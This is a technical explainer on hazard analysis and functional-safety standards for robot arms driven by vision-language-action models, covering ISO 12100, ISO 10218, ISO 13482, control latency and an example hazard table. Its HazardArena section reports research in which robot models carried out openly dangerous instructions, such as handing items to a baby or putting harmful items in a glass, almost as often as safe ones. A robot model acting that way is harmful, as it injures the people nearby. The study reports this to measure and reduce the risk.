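# Functional-safety hazard analysis of robots driven by vision-language models

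## Functional safety, the robot standards and how a vision-language robot works

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system acting correctly at the moment of danger. Unlike a steel fence, a switch that cuts the power when somebody opens a gate protects people only if the switch, the wiring and the logic behind it all work. The term also refers to the engineering discipline that deals with how far people can rely on such protections. Its main tool is the hazard analysis, in which the maker lists the ways the machine could injure somebody, estimates how severe and how likely each injury is, and decides which protective functions the machine needs and how reliable each must be.

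Robot makers have worked this way for decades, mostly with machines that repeat motions a programmer wrote. A vision-language robot takes camera images and an instruction in everyday words ("put the mug on the shelf"), and trained neural networks turn them into motion. The maker still needs a hazard analysis, even though in the most direct designs no programmer wrote the motion and nobody can work it out in advance by inspecting the network.

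### A press and its light curtain

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability.

A metal press shows how harm, hazard and risk differ. A worker lays a sheet in the die, the ram comes down with many tonnes of force, and the worker takes out the part. The harm is a crushed hand. The hazard is the closing ram, whether or not anybody is near it. The risk depends on how often hands enter the die, how fast the ram closes and whether a worker could pull back in time. Machines of the same kind can therefore differ widely in risk. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the standard for finished robot installations, contrasts handling a small hot metal bolt with handling a large box of paper tissues.

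To reduce the risk, the builder puts a light curtain in front of the die: two posts with a row of infrared beams between them. When a hand interrupts a beam, the receiver switches off its output, a relay opens and the brake stops the ram. The whole sequence from beam to brake is a safety function, meaning a function of the machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Each hand in the beams is a demand on that function, and the stationary ram is the safe state. (A press makes this easy. A walking robot that simply halts may fall on somebody.)

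Suppose the relay's contacts weld together after some years of use. This is a random hardware failure, in which a part wears or degrades and fails at an unpredictable time. Such failures still occur at a statistically predictable rate. A manufacturer with enough test results knows roughly how many relays fail per million hours, and an engineer can combine the figures for the receiver, relay and brake into one for the whole function. A second relay in series makes losing the function much less likely, because two independent relays seldom weld at around the same time.

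Or suppose that every part is sound, but the designer placed the curtain 10 cm from the die and the ram takes 0.2 s to stop. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 40 cm in that time, so it reaches the die while the ram is still closing. The protection fails on every such reach, on every press built from the same drawing, and a duplicate curtain in the same place fails too. This is a systematic failure, which people introduce through specification, design or training and which recurs whenever the same conditions do. Counting worn relays does not help prevent such failures, so engineers rely on reviews, tests and rules for writing software.

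A performance level (PL) is the ISO 13849-1 grade for how reliably a safety function must work or does work, from a (lowest) to e (highest). A safety integrity level (SIL) is the corresponding grade in IEC 61508, from 1 to 4, of which machinery uses only 1 to 3. Each grade limits the average rate of dangerous hardware failures per hour. Each also comes with requirements against systematic failure, because even a perfectly reliable relay can't make up for a badly placed light curtain.

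### Which standard governs what

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026) describes three types of machinery standard and how the type determines which standard takes precedence when two conflict.

Type-A standards contain the concepts and design principles that apply to all machinery. The only one on the British list is ISO 12100. Under its method, the maker first determines the limits of the machine, then identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and finally reduces them. The maker preferably designs the hazard out, otherwise uses guards and protective devices, and only then relies on warnings. The Department for Business and Trade notes that applying ISO 12100 alone gives a maker a framework, but not a full presumption that the machine meets the law.

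Type-B standards each deal with one aspect of safety across many types of machine. Two of them, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, cover the safety-related parts of control systems. They overlap so much that the robot standards state required grades in pairs, such as "PL d or SIL 2", and the builder can use either standard.

IEC 62061 adapts the approach of IEC 61508 to machinery. IEC 61508 is the generic standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and it provides the most detailed rules for safety software. It is not in the British list of type-B machinery standards, but ISO 10218-2 cites the hardware part of IEC 61508 among the documents it relies on.

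Each type-C standard covers a particular category of machine. Three apply to robots: ISO 10218-1 covers the industrial robot, which is legally a partly completed machine; ISO 10218-2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, workpieces and surroundings; and ISO 13482 covers robots that serve people outside industry.

| Standard | Type | Subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | A | General method of risk assessment and risk reduction | 2010 |
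| ISO 13849-1 | B | Safety-related control systems, with grades PL a to e | 2023 |
| IEC 62061 | B | Safety-related control systems, with grades SIL 1 to 3 | 2021, amended 2024 |
| IEC 61508 | Outside the scheme | Generic parent for all industries, with grades SIL 1 to 4 | 2010 (Part 2, as ISO 10218-2 cites it) |
| ISO 10218-1 | C | The industrial robot | 2025 |
| ISO 10218-2 | C | The finished robot application and its cell | 2025 |
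| ISO 13482 | C | Personal care robots; service robots in the coming edition | 2014 |

When standards conflict, the type-C standard takes precedence. One example is the grade required for a protective stop, which halts a robot when a protective device such as a light curtain responds. ISO 13849-1 gives a general procedure for deriving the grade from the risk, while ISO 10218-2, the type-C standard, lists a default grade for each robot safety function. The default for a protective stop is PL d or SIL 2, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of ISO's robotics committee. The designer of a robot cell either uses that default or carries out the more comprehensive risk assessment that the standard allows instead.

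A type-C standard takes precedence only for machines designed and built according to it, and only where it has a provision to apply. These limits matter for learned robots. The table of contents of ISO 10218-2 has more than a hundred headings, including cybersecurity, payload setting and manual loading stations, but none mentions machine learning or artificial intelligence. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, comes closer, with a clause of about one page on "hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". Where the robot standards have nothing specific, the analyst returns to the general method of ISO 12100.

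Whether an arm falls under ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 depends more on its use than on its hardware. The same arm could fall under ISO 10218-2 at a packing bench and under ISO 13482 in a hotel lobby. ISO 10218 is meant for workplaces, including warehouses and laboratories, that keep the public out and where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes service robots, consumer products and hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal. The last exclusion is a problem for a robot that will pick up whatever somebody names.

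Even in industry, the unit of analysis is the application. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because it holds that only an application can be collaborative, and its definition of an application includes the workpieces and the task program. With a vision-language robot, a typed sentence replaces much of the task program, so an analyst has to decide whether each new sentence creates a new application. This question rarely arose when changing the task meant hiring a programmer.

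### Where the texts stand

ISO published the current ISO 10218 in February 2025 in place of the 2011 edition. The revision absorbed an earlier specification on robots that share space with people, ISO/TS 15066, and added requirements on cybersecurity. It also largely dropped the old blanket demand of PL d for safety functions in favour of the function-by-function list. (IBF Solutions calls the annex with that list informative. ISO's own contents page marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, that is, binding on anyone who claims conformity.)

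The new edition became a harmonised standard in the European Union on 7 September 2026, when the Official Journal published *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (European Commission, 2026). A maker who follows the standard is now presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. Older commentary is out of date on this point, including *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which described the 2025 text as an international document without European endorsement.

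The current listing of ISO 10218 under the 2006 Machinery Directive ends on 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive and the Commission's decision repeals the whole list. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reported in October 2026 that the Commission expected to publish a first list under the Regulation before the end of the year. That list should keep the vast majority of existing entries, with restrictions on some where the standard does not meet the Regulation's new requirements. Anyone who relies on ISO 10218 for a European sale in 2027 should check the new list and any restriction on the standard's entry.

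ISO 13482 is being revised more slowly. ISO registered the final draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, on 24 July 2025, and the draft was still in its approval phase in mid-2026. ISO does not seem to have announced its publication since, so the 2014 edition remains the one to use. The new edition widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in personal, professional and commercial use. Another ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would collect the requirements common to industrial and service robots in a single type-B standard, but it was only a working draft in April 2026.

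### From camera to motor

The numerical examples from here on use an invented robot, called the example arm. It has seven joints on a fixed base, a moving mass of 20 kg, a payload of 5 kg and a working speed of 1.0 m/s. Its controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a natural-language instruction into motion commands. A user types the instruction "put the mug on the shelf".

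The camera delivers perhaps 30 images a second, each recording what surfaces look like from one side. An image can give evidence of an object's shape while leaving its mass, its friction and its contact with other things uncertain (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*). For example, a full mug and an empty one may look alike.

An image encoder then cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. What those numbers capture depends on how the encoder was trained. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes encoders trained on pairs of images and captions, such as SigLIP, from those trained on unlabelled images, such as DINOv2. Caption training ties the features to words, while training without captions preserves finer geometry. Several robot models, including OpenVLA, use both encoders side by side. The distinction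 matters for safety because a good match between image and word does not determine how accurately the robot will locate the object, so an encoder can correctly identify a mug and still contribute to a grasp that is centimetres off.

The language model combines the encoded image, the encoded instruction and usually the joint positions into another set of numbers. In π0, a widely cited VLA, the language model is a Gemma model with about two billion parameters. An end-to-end model need not produce, at any stage, a readable position such as "mug, 62 cm ahead, 10 cm left" that an engineer could check with a tape measure.

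From these numbers the action generator produces motion commands. Some models divide the range of each movement into bins and pick a bin as a language model picks the next word; with 256 bins over half a metre, each step is about 2 mm. Others generate continuous values. In the method called flow matching, which π0 uses, the generator starts from random numbers A, one for every joint at every instant of the coming motion, and improves them all together in small steps:

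A ← A + δ · v(A, s, o)

Here o stands for the image, the words and the joint readings, s runs from 0 to 1 as the process advances, δ is the step size, and v is the trained network, which gives the direction of the next correction. With δ = 0.1, the random numbers become a smooth motion in ten steps. Because the starting numbers are random, the same image and instruction can lead to somewhat different motions on different runs. A failure built in during training may then show up on one attempt in fifty and look like a random fault, although no component has degraded and replacing the computer would not fix it.

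The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of motion commands that it produces all at once and the robot executes before the next chunk arrives. The example arm's chunk lasts 1 s. At 50 commands a second for each of seven joints, it contains 350 numbers.

After that, a motion controller, running perhaps 1,000 times a second, reads the joint sensors, fills in the path between one command and the next, and computes what each motor should do. The drives regulate the current in the motor windings at an even higher rate. Engineers have long built and certified such controllers and drives, but the trained models between the camera and the controller, called the learned chain, are new.

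The rates differ by orders of magnitude, and the slow part determines how soon the arm can respond to a surprise. The example arm needs 0.2 s to compute a chunk. To keep moving without pauses, it computes each chunk while it executes the one before:

- at 0 s the model takes an image and starts to compute;
- at 0.2 s the arm begins to execute the resulting chunk;
- at 1.0 s the model takes its next image;
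- at 1.2 s the arm begins the next chunk.

If a hand comes into view just after 0 s, the model does not use an image of it until 1.0 s, and the hand can affect the robot's motion only from 1.2 s. At 1.0 m/s, the tool may have travelled 1.2 m by then. The model receives only one of every 30 images the camera delivers. The fast motion controller does not help, because it compares the joints with their commanded positions and has no information about hands, so it will follow even an outdated command precisely.

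A designer can shorten the delay by having the arm drop the rest of each chunk as soon as a newer one is ready. A new chunk would then arrive every 0.2 s, and the worst delay would fall to 0.4 s, or 0.4 m of travel. But as Gao and colleagues describe, the designer must then decide when new observations should replace a motion already under way. If the new chunk conflicts with the old one halfway through a reach, the switch can jerk the arm. Both figures hold only if the model responds correctly once it has an image with a hand in it.

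### Fixed skills or direct motion commands

In an older and still common type of vision-language robot, a language model chooses from a list of skills instead of controlling the joints directly. It outputs calls such as `pick(mug)` and then `place(mug, shelf)`, and a conventional program carries out each one. An engineer wrote that program, capped the robot's speed and tested its approach path, and can make the program reject positions outside the work area.

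A fixed set of skills makes hazard analysis much easier because the analyst can examine each one. However, the robot can still select the wrong skill or object, or run skills in the wrong order. For example, it may perform `pick` and `hand_over` flawlessly but bring bleach to someone who asked for water. The object's position also usually comes from learned perception, so even a tested grasping routine can close on the wrong spot.

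An end-to-end VLA has no such menu. It outputs the 350 numbers, and any combination within the joint limits is possible, whether a person would call it reaching, pushing or throwing. The analyst therefore loses the inventory of motions. Developers accept this because a robot with a dozen skills is stuck when the task needs a thirteenth. According to Xu and colleagues, these models came about largely because the older pipelines of separate modules were brittle.

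Many current systems combine discrete high-level steps with continuously generated motion. π0.5, a successor to π0, first chooses a high-level step and then generates a chunk of motion to match. Such a robot may display a readable plan, such as "pick up the mug". The plan influences the motion but does not bound it, because another trained network produces the motion. It would therefore be a mistake to analyse the plan as a call to a fixed skill.

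An engineer would struggle to treat the learned chain as the press builder treated the light curtain. The camera, computer, drives and brakes have failure rates, but the trained weights do not wear out, so they have no failure rate in that sense. Their failures are systematic, and the usual defences against systematic failure require a specification to check the design against. Nobody can fully specify what "mug" should mean in terms of pixels. Even after a failure, the cause is hard to identify. Gao and colleagues discuss a gripper that closes without securing the cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the execution late. Telling these apart requires evidence from the components concerned, but an end-to-end network may have no separate position estimate to inspect.

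The grades PL and SIL apply to functions that engineers build from parts of known reliability and from software they can check against a specification. The learned chain has neither. Engineers therefore have to work out, step by step, how much of the established analysis still applies and whether protection built outside the chain can make up for the rest.

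## Setting the limits of use and listing the hazards

A risk assessment under ISO 12100 starts by setting the limits of the machine, which cover who will use it, for what, where and for how long. The analyst then looks for hazards within those limits. Setting the limits takes a page or two of routine text for most machines, but it is the hardest part of the early analysis for a robot marketed as able to attempt any typed instruction.

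### What the limits contain

ISO 12100 sorts the limits into use, space and time. The use limits describe the intended tasks and the people involved, including their training, age and physical abilities. The space limits cover the machine's range of movement and the room people need around it. The time limits cover its working life and service intervals. If the robot is driven by a learned model, the analyst should also record the version of the trained weights, since the same hardware can move differently under a new version.

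The use limits include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, such as a worker propping a gate open to save time. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 adds such misuse to its scope. With a vision-language robot, much of the misuse will take the form of text instructions. For example, a packer might type "hold this while I cut it", or a care worker in a hurry might type "give Mr Hale his tablets". Both requests would be reasonable to make of a human colleague, and the interface accepts them, so marking them "not intended" in the file does not address them.

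After setting the limits, the analyst goes through the machine's whole life, from installation to dismantling, and records what could hurt somebody. A useful entry separates the hazard (a hot pan), the hazardous situation (a resident within reach of it), the hazardous event (the pan tips) and the harm (a scald). Entries that list only "hot pan" are hard to grade later and even harder to protect against.

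ISO 10218-2 leaves this general procedure to ISO 12100 and specifies the information the analyst must use in it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition listed ten basic tasks, mostly in operation, setting and maintenance. The 2025 edition lists 22, including commissioning, changes to the application, software integration, reinstallation and disposal. The longer list helps here because it includes software integration, during which an engineer loads new weights onto the example arm and tries a dozen instructions while standing close enough to watch the gripper. In normal production, nobody would stand there while an untried model moved the arm.

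The analyst also has to mark which tasks are collaborative. In ISO's terms, a robot application may be a collaborative application, which contains collaborative tasks. During one shift, the arm may lift boxes into a carton while the packer works at the far end of the bench, then press down a flap while the packer holds the carton still. Only the pressing is collaborative, and for collaborative tasks the 2025 edition adds a contact assessment. The integrator, the firm that builds the finished installation, analyses the force, the pressure and whether the contact is quasi-static (the robot clamps a body part against something) or transient (the body part can recoil). None of this can be read off the arm's data sheet. With a VLA, a few words in a command can change the marking, because "give me the mug" brings a person's hand into the motion, while "put the mug on the shelf" does not.

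### The packing bench and the kitchen counter

The example arm puts boxed household appliances into shipping cartons at the packing bench. Two adult packers work beside it. Their employer has trained them on the robot, and they know where the emergency stop is. A technician comes when something jams, and a cleaner comes at night. The analyst can list all these people by role, and the employer can keep everybody else away. ISO 10218-1 covers the arm, and ISO 10218-2 covers the bench.

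In another setting, the same arm sits on a kitchen counter in a care home and fetches cups, plates and packets. Some residents have dementia or poor sight, and some hold on to the counter to stay upright. The permanent staff have been trained, but the agency worker on a first shift has not, and grandchildren also visit. Nobody can assume that a person near the arm has read a manual, will remember it, or will step back when the arm moves. ISO's working draft of common robot requirements describes service robots as usable with people of "any age or ability", which covers everyone in this kitchen. The standard that applies to this use is ISO 13482.

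The current edition of ISO 13482, published in 2014, is a slightly awkward fit for an arm bolted to a counter. It concerns personal care robots, and the types it names are mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. ISO's guidance document *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482 — Part 2* discusses using the standard for all service robots, and the 2024 draft of the second edition expressly covers stationary ones. A maker who relies on the 2014 edition should record why it applies and use the guidance alongside it.

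Several exclusions could move the arm out of one standard or the other:

- **Medical use.** Both standards exclude medical devices. An arm that brings a cup of tea is not one. If the maker advertises it for giving out prescribed medicines, it may become one, and Mr Hale's tablets then raise a legal question before they raise a technical one.
- **A locked kitchen.** A maker might bar residents from the kitchen and treat it as an ordinary workplace under ISO 10218. The argument has some force, since that standard depends on keeping the public out. But Hartmann and colleagues list hygienic applications among the environments that the 2025 edition of Part 1 excludes, so food preparation may take the arm out of scope again.
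- **Dangerous loads.** If the bench starts to pack drain cleaner, the hazards of the acid or alkali itself fall outside ISO 10218-2.
- **Two markets.** The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope. A maker who sells one arm for both places would have to satisfy ISO 13482 for the kitchen as well as ISO 10218 for the bench.

When a standard excludes a use, its ready-made requirements don't cover that use, and the analyst has to work out the missing ones from ISO 12100. The exclusion doesn't forbid the use.

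Safety figures that suit the packers may not suit the residents. In the introduction to the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, ISO wrote that later editions might include more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. Ten years later, the draft still carried a warning about ISO 13855, the standard for placing safeguards according to how fast people approach. Anyone using the figures in that standard must consider whether they are relevant to the intended users, especially elderly people and children.

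The two editions also differ in whose or what's safety they cover. ISO's 2014 scope includes domestic animals and property "where appropriate", calling them safety-related objects. The stated scope of the 2024 draft is limited primarily to human safety.

### A task list that nobody can close

The 22 kinds of task in ISO 10218-2 are phases of a machine's life, so the analyst still has to specify what the robot does during normal operation. A robot that accepts any sentence as an instruction has no finite list of tasks. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that tasks in open settings combine without practical limit, which makes it infeasible to specify and test them all.

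The number of instructions to review grows quickly with the robot's vocabulary. Suppose a bench robot needs 4 verbs, 20 products and 5 destinations. That gives 400 instructions, which an analyst can review in about 13 hours at two minutes each. If a kitchen robot needs 15 verbs, 80 objects and 80 destinations, there are 96,000 instructions, and reviewing them takes 3,200 hours. Allowing words such as "quickly" or phrases such as "the other one" would increase the number further.

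One remedy is to have the packers choose instructions from a menu and have a conventional program reject everything else. This suits the bench, where the work is repetitive, but in the kitchen it removes most of what the buyer paid for. The menu also restricts only the instructions, not the motions the model produces, so an end-to-end VLA told to pick up a box can still close its gripper on the knife beside it.

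Restricting the objects changes the physical scene, so it works whatever the model does. If the bleach is in a locked cupboard beyond the arm's reach, the arm cannot pour it. ISO 12100 prefers designing hazards out, and this is about as close to that as a kitchen gets. The drawbacks are that no knives or kettle can be kept near the robot, and that tired staff have to follow the rule every day, so somebody will eventually leave the scissors out.

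Examining objects one at a time misses some hazards that arise only when two objects are combined. A power bank on a tray is harmless, and so is an empty hob, but a power bank on a hob is a hazard. Eighty objects form 3,160 pairs to check.

A defined operating domain, an idea familiar from automated driving, restricts the conditions in which a robot may run. A fixed kitchen arm, for example, might run only when the hob is off, the light is good and a trained member of staff is on duty. A relay can enforce the hob condition, but no simple sensor can confirm that there are no confused residents nearby. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, raises a more basic objection, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that a domestic humanoid that is safe only in standardised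 rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic humanoid, because homes normally contain children, pets and clutter. This objection is strong for a robot that walks from room to room, but weaker for a fixed arm, which can still be useful at one counter with the hob off.

The remaining option is to list kinds of harm instead of tasks. A person can be struck, crushed, cut, burned, poisoned, electrocuted, choked or frightened into a fall, and that list grows slowly however many instructions users invent. The analyst then tags each object with a few properties such as sharp, hot, heavy, wet, live, toxic, edible and flammable. Eight properties make 36 combinations, counting each with itself, and these replace the 3,160 pairs of objects. This method is less precise, since a rule against "wet near live" also forbids a glass of water beside the toaster. It also doesn't show how often users will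 ask for something that leads to a given harm, such as poisoning, which makes the risk harder to grade.

For the bench, a menu and a controlled set of objects make the list almost closed, so the established method for operating tasks applies with few changes. The kitchen analysis needs to be organized by class of harm, with the most dangerous objects kept physically out of reach and switches enforcing whatever operating conditions they can. With this approach, a new sentence does not create a new application if the file already covers the verbs, objects, places and people it involves. Otherwise, the sentence changes the application, and somebody has to assess the change before the robot acts on it.

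### Hazards of force and hazards of meaning

ISO 12100 groups hazards mostly by physical origin: mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise, vibration, radiation, materials and substances, poor ergonomics, the machine's surroundings, and combinations of these. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 adopted ten such groups. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition has seven because its list now covers only the bare robot, leaving noise and the surroundings to the integrator.

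The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 groups hazards under fifteen headings. Ten resemble the industrial ones: batteries, stored energy, static electricity, the robot's shape, emissions, electromagnetic interference, robot motion, contact with moving parts, durability, and environmental conditions. The other five describe situations more than forms of energy: start-up and restart, stress and posture, incorrect autonomous decisions, people's lack of awareness of the robot, and errors in localisation and navigation.

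A semantic hazard depends on what objects and instructions mean, as when the arm hands bleach to someone who asked for water. The standards already cover poisoning under materials and substances, but an analyst normally fills in that row by checking what the machine contains or gives off, such as oil, dust or fumes. That check does not cover bleach that was already in the kitchen. The arm creates the hazard by handing it to the person, even if it moves at an acceptable speed.

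The closest heading is the one on incorrect autonomous decisions, but it covers only half the cases. If a resident types "pour the blue bottle into my glass" and the bottle contains bleach, a robot arm that follows the instruction has arguably made no incorrect decision. The file should therefore list the outcome, bleach in a glass, whether the mistake lies in the model or in the instruction.

Kim and colleagues divide robot safety into three kinds, which makes such gaps easier to find. Action safety concerns physical execution within defined limits, with no collisions, joints within their range and low contact forces. Decision safety concerns whether the behaviour is appropriate to the objects and the context. In one of their examples, the robot must not place a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy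 over repeated use. Kim and colleagues argue for keeping the three separate because a filter on physical motion cannot infer when handing over a knife is dangerous, while a system that reasons about context is too slow to prevent a collision.

To use this as a checklist, the analyst goes through each task three times, asking first whether the motion could hurt somebody, then whether a faultless motion could do so given the objects and person present, and finally whether the person's own reaction could. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. For example, Kim and colleagues classify pouring coffee too fast under decision safety, though flow rate is a physical quantity that an engineer could limit.

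Human-centred safety is the most loosely defined of the three, because its definition depends on how people perceive the robot, whereas ISO 12100 defines harm as injury or damage to health. Under ISO 12100, a resident who dislikes the arm has not been harmed, but one who steps back from it in alarm and breaks a hip has. ISO 13482 also treats mental stress as a hazard in its own right. Analysts will find less research on human-centred safety. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety.

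### Same motion, different scene

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a VLA avoids semantic hazards, such as a fork in a socket, simply because its language model has absorbed a great deal of text about them. They devised 51 risky household scenarios in seven categories, which they derived from ISO 13482:2014 and a Google DeepMind report on robot data collection. Electrical and chemical hazards have 11 scenarios each, fire has 9, and food, personal injury, privacy and property have 5 each.

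Every dangerous scenario has safe versions with the same kind of scene, starting conditions and movement. Only the object or its destination changes, along with the matching words in the instruction. For example, the arm puts a power bank on a cooktop in the dangerous version and on a tray in the safe one. If a robot fails to push a fork into a power strip, it may have refused or it may lack the skill. Its success rate on the safe version helps to tell which.

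The researchers trained four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, none of which included a dangerous instruction. They then ran the ten tasks and a dangerous version of each in simulation, and recorded three stages. An attempt meant that the gripper came within 10 cm of the relevant object. A commitment meant that the gripper or object reached a position where harm was imminent. Success in a dangerous scene meant that the harm occurred.

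π0, the most capable of the four, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones, and it reached the commitment stage in 61% of the dangerous runs. When the task was to hand something to a baby, it succeeded in 71% of safe runs and 67% of dangerous runs. Training on safe tasks alone had raised both kinds of success together. Early in training π0 never managed to drop a harmful item into a drinking glass; by the end it did so in 34% of runs.

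The clearest exception was the egg in the microwave, where π0's commitment rate fell from 35% in the safe version to 11% in the dangerous version. The drop might reflect some caution, or the dangerous version might have been harder to carry out.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on hardware. They ran π0 on a Franka Panda, which has seven joints like the example arm, with 100 trials per instruction. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip was unplugged and the cigarette was unlit. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

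They also tried a remedy, which was to add an equal number of demonstrations in which the arm receives a dangerous instruction, approaches and then withdraws. Dangerous completions on the real arm fell to 0.4%, and safe completions stayed at 47.4%. This is a large effect for a cheap change. Still, the demonstrations came from the same set of scenarios as the tests, so the result says little about a danger that nobody thought to demonstrate. In simulation, the failures that remained clustered in twins that look alike, such as the handover to the baby. (A separate model that screened each task beforehand caught every electrical and fire hazard and missed every property hazard.)

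The dangerous instructions in HazardArena name the dangerous act openly, so the benchmark measures how readily a model carries out a bad request, not how often it would fetch bleach when asked for water. The four models were also research systems with modest training, and a commercial product may do better. Even so, an analyst cannot remove a hazard from the list by assuming the model will refuse, unless tests in similar scenes have shown that this model does. A more skilful model is not necessarily safer, as the rise during training shows.

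### Ten hazards for the example arm

The table lists ten hazards for the arm in both settings. A real file would list many more, including the arm's electrical hazards. Each cell for a setting gives the person harmed, then the trigger.

| No. | Hazard | Packing bench | Kitchen counter | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving arm strikes someone | Packer: reaches for a carton just after the model has taken an image | Resident: leans across the counter and does not draw back | Person within reach while the tool is moving |
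| 2 | Arm traps a hand | Packer: steadies a carton while the arm presses the flap | Resident: grips the counter edge for balance | Joint torque rises while the joint almost stops |
| 3 | Load falls | Packer: arm lifts a box by its loose lid | Resident: a wet jar slips from the gripper | Weight at the wrist drops suddenly |
| 4 | Sharp object | Packer: asks for the tape, and the arm brings the box cutter | Resident: arm offers a knife blade first | Blade in the gripper near a person |
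| 5 | Hot object or liquid | Packer: arm drags a hot-glue gun across a forearm | Resident: arm tilts a full kettle beside a hand | Hot item moving or tilting near a person |
| 6 | Poisonous product | Packer: asks for water and gets label remover | Resident: asks for water and gets bleach | Bottle differs from the one requested |
| 7 | Fire | Both packers: arm crushes a lithium battery into a full carton | Everyone in the building: arm puts a tea towel on a hot hob | Crushed battery, or fabric on a heat source |
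| 8 | Wrong food | Nobody, while the bench packs no food | Resident with an allergy: arm serves someone else's plate | Plate does not match the person |
| 9 | Arm starts during other work | Technician: clears a jam as a packer sends an instruction | Care worker: wipes the counter as a resident sends an instruction | Arm accepts an instruction with someone in reach |
| 10 | Fright or misplaced trust | Packer: jerks back into a shelf | Resident: steps back and falls, or leans on the arm for support | Sudden retreat, or a load on the arm that no task explains |

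The two lists are nearly the same, except that row 8 does not apply at the bench. The two places differ mainly in how people respond to the hazards. In row 1, the tool may travel up to 1.2 m before the model's output can reflect a newly arrived hand. A trained packer will often have pulled away by then, but a resident who is holding the counter may not have. In row 6, a packer will probably smell the label remover, while a resident with dementia may drink the bleach. These differences will matter when the analyst grades each risk.

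Conventional sensors can detect the signs in the last column for rows 1, 2, 3 and 9, which are presence, torque, weight and the state of the controller. In rows 4 to 8 the sign depends on what an object is or whom it is for, so detecting it seems to require the same kind of learned perception that may have caused the problem. A designer can sometimes use a conventional sensor instead. A barcode reader can identify a bottle that carries a barcode, a temperature sensor can detect a hot kettle, and the hob's own switch can show whether the hob is on. Row 10 is the least satisfactory because its clearest sign appears only when a person is already falling.

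HazardArena's electrical, property and privacy categories have no row here. A fuller file would need an electrical row for what the arm does to other equipment, such as pouring water over a power strip. The case for a property row is less clear. Under ISO 12100, throwing away a wedding ring is not a harm, though throwing away a hearing aid comes closer to one, and the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 allows for property to be considered. The arm's camera will also see residents and perhaps their medication charts. The 2024 draft covers data privacy and cybersecurity in its requirements for the control system, so the analyst should at least record the privacy issue and say who is handling it.

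### Missing tests for robots in homes

Rows such as 10 relate to Lee's main criticism, which concerns the revision of ISO 13482. Lee grants that the standard covers hazard identification, risk assessment and intended use, and that the related guidance mentions non-contact hazards, including unpredictability. But Lee finds that binding criteria, test methods and enforcement are missing for hazards that arise when a person and a robot affect each other's behavior. The robot changes what the person does, and this changes what the robot perceives and does next. For example, a resident who has seen the arm slow down for her every morning may learn to reach straight past it, which a test of the arm alone would not reveal.

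The 2024 draft supports part of Lee's criticism. It does address testing, with subclauses on verification and validation for most hazards, including autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot. But the annexes with example evaluation methods cover only braking distance and robots that board lifts, not the mutual adaptation that worries Lee. The complaint about enforcement seems misplaced, because regulators and courts enforce safety rules, not ISO committees.

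Lee also argues that a committee must make value judgements to write such tests, because it has to decide whose gait and reactions count as normal. According to Lee, the working groups do not systematically include older people, the main intended users of care robots. ISO's committee does not seem to have replied publicly.

Other groups have started on related problems. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* is a survey by a working group that wants to standardise terms and technical specifications for humanoids' social behaviour, including distance, touch, gaze and timing. In South Korea, the state robot industry institute and others have begun to draft safety guidelines and verification criteria for humanoids, according to an October newspaper report, *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응* (김, 2026). The drafters plan to include tests on real robots,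 and the government intends to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027. Neither effort has yet produced a test that the maker of a kitchen arm can run, so for now the maker has to choose the participants, tasks and pass mark, and be ready to justify these choices to whoever reviews the file.

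## Estimating risk and setting the required reliability

After listing the hazards, the analyst estimates the risk of each one, because the risk determines how reliable the protection must be. Under ISO 12100, risk depends on the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability depends on how often and how long people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether people can avoid the harm once the event begins.

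### The risk graph

ISO 13849-1 turns these estimates into a required performance level (PLr) with a risk graph, a decision tree of three questions with two answers each. Jacobs, in *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, summarises the answers:

- **Severity.** S1 is slight harm, usually reversible, such as a bruise. S2 is severe harm, usually irreversible, and includes death.
- **Exposure.** F1 means seldom or briefly, F2 often or for a long time. As a rule of thumb, the analyst chooses F2 if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes. F1 is acceptable if they enter no more often than that and spend at most a twentieth of the operating time there.
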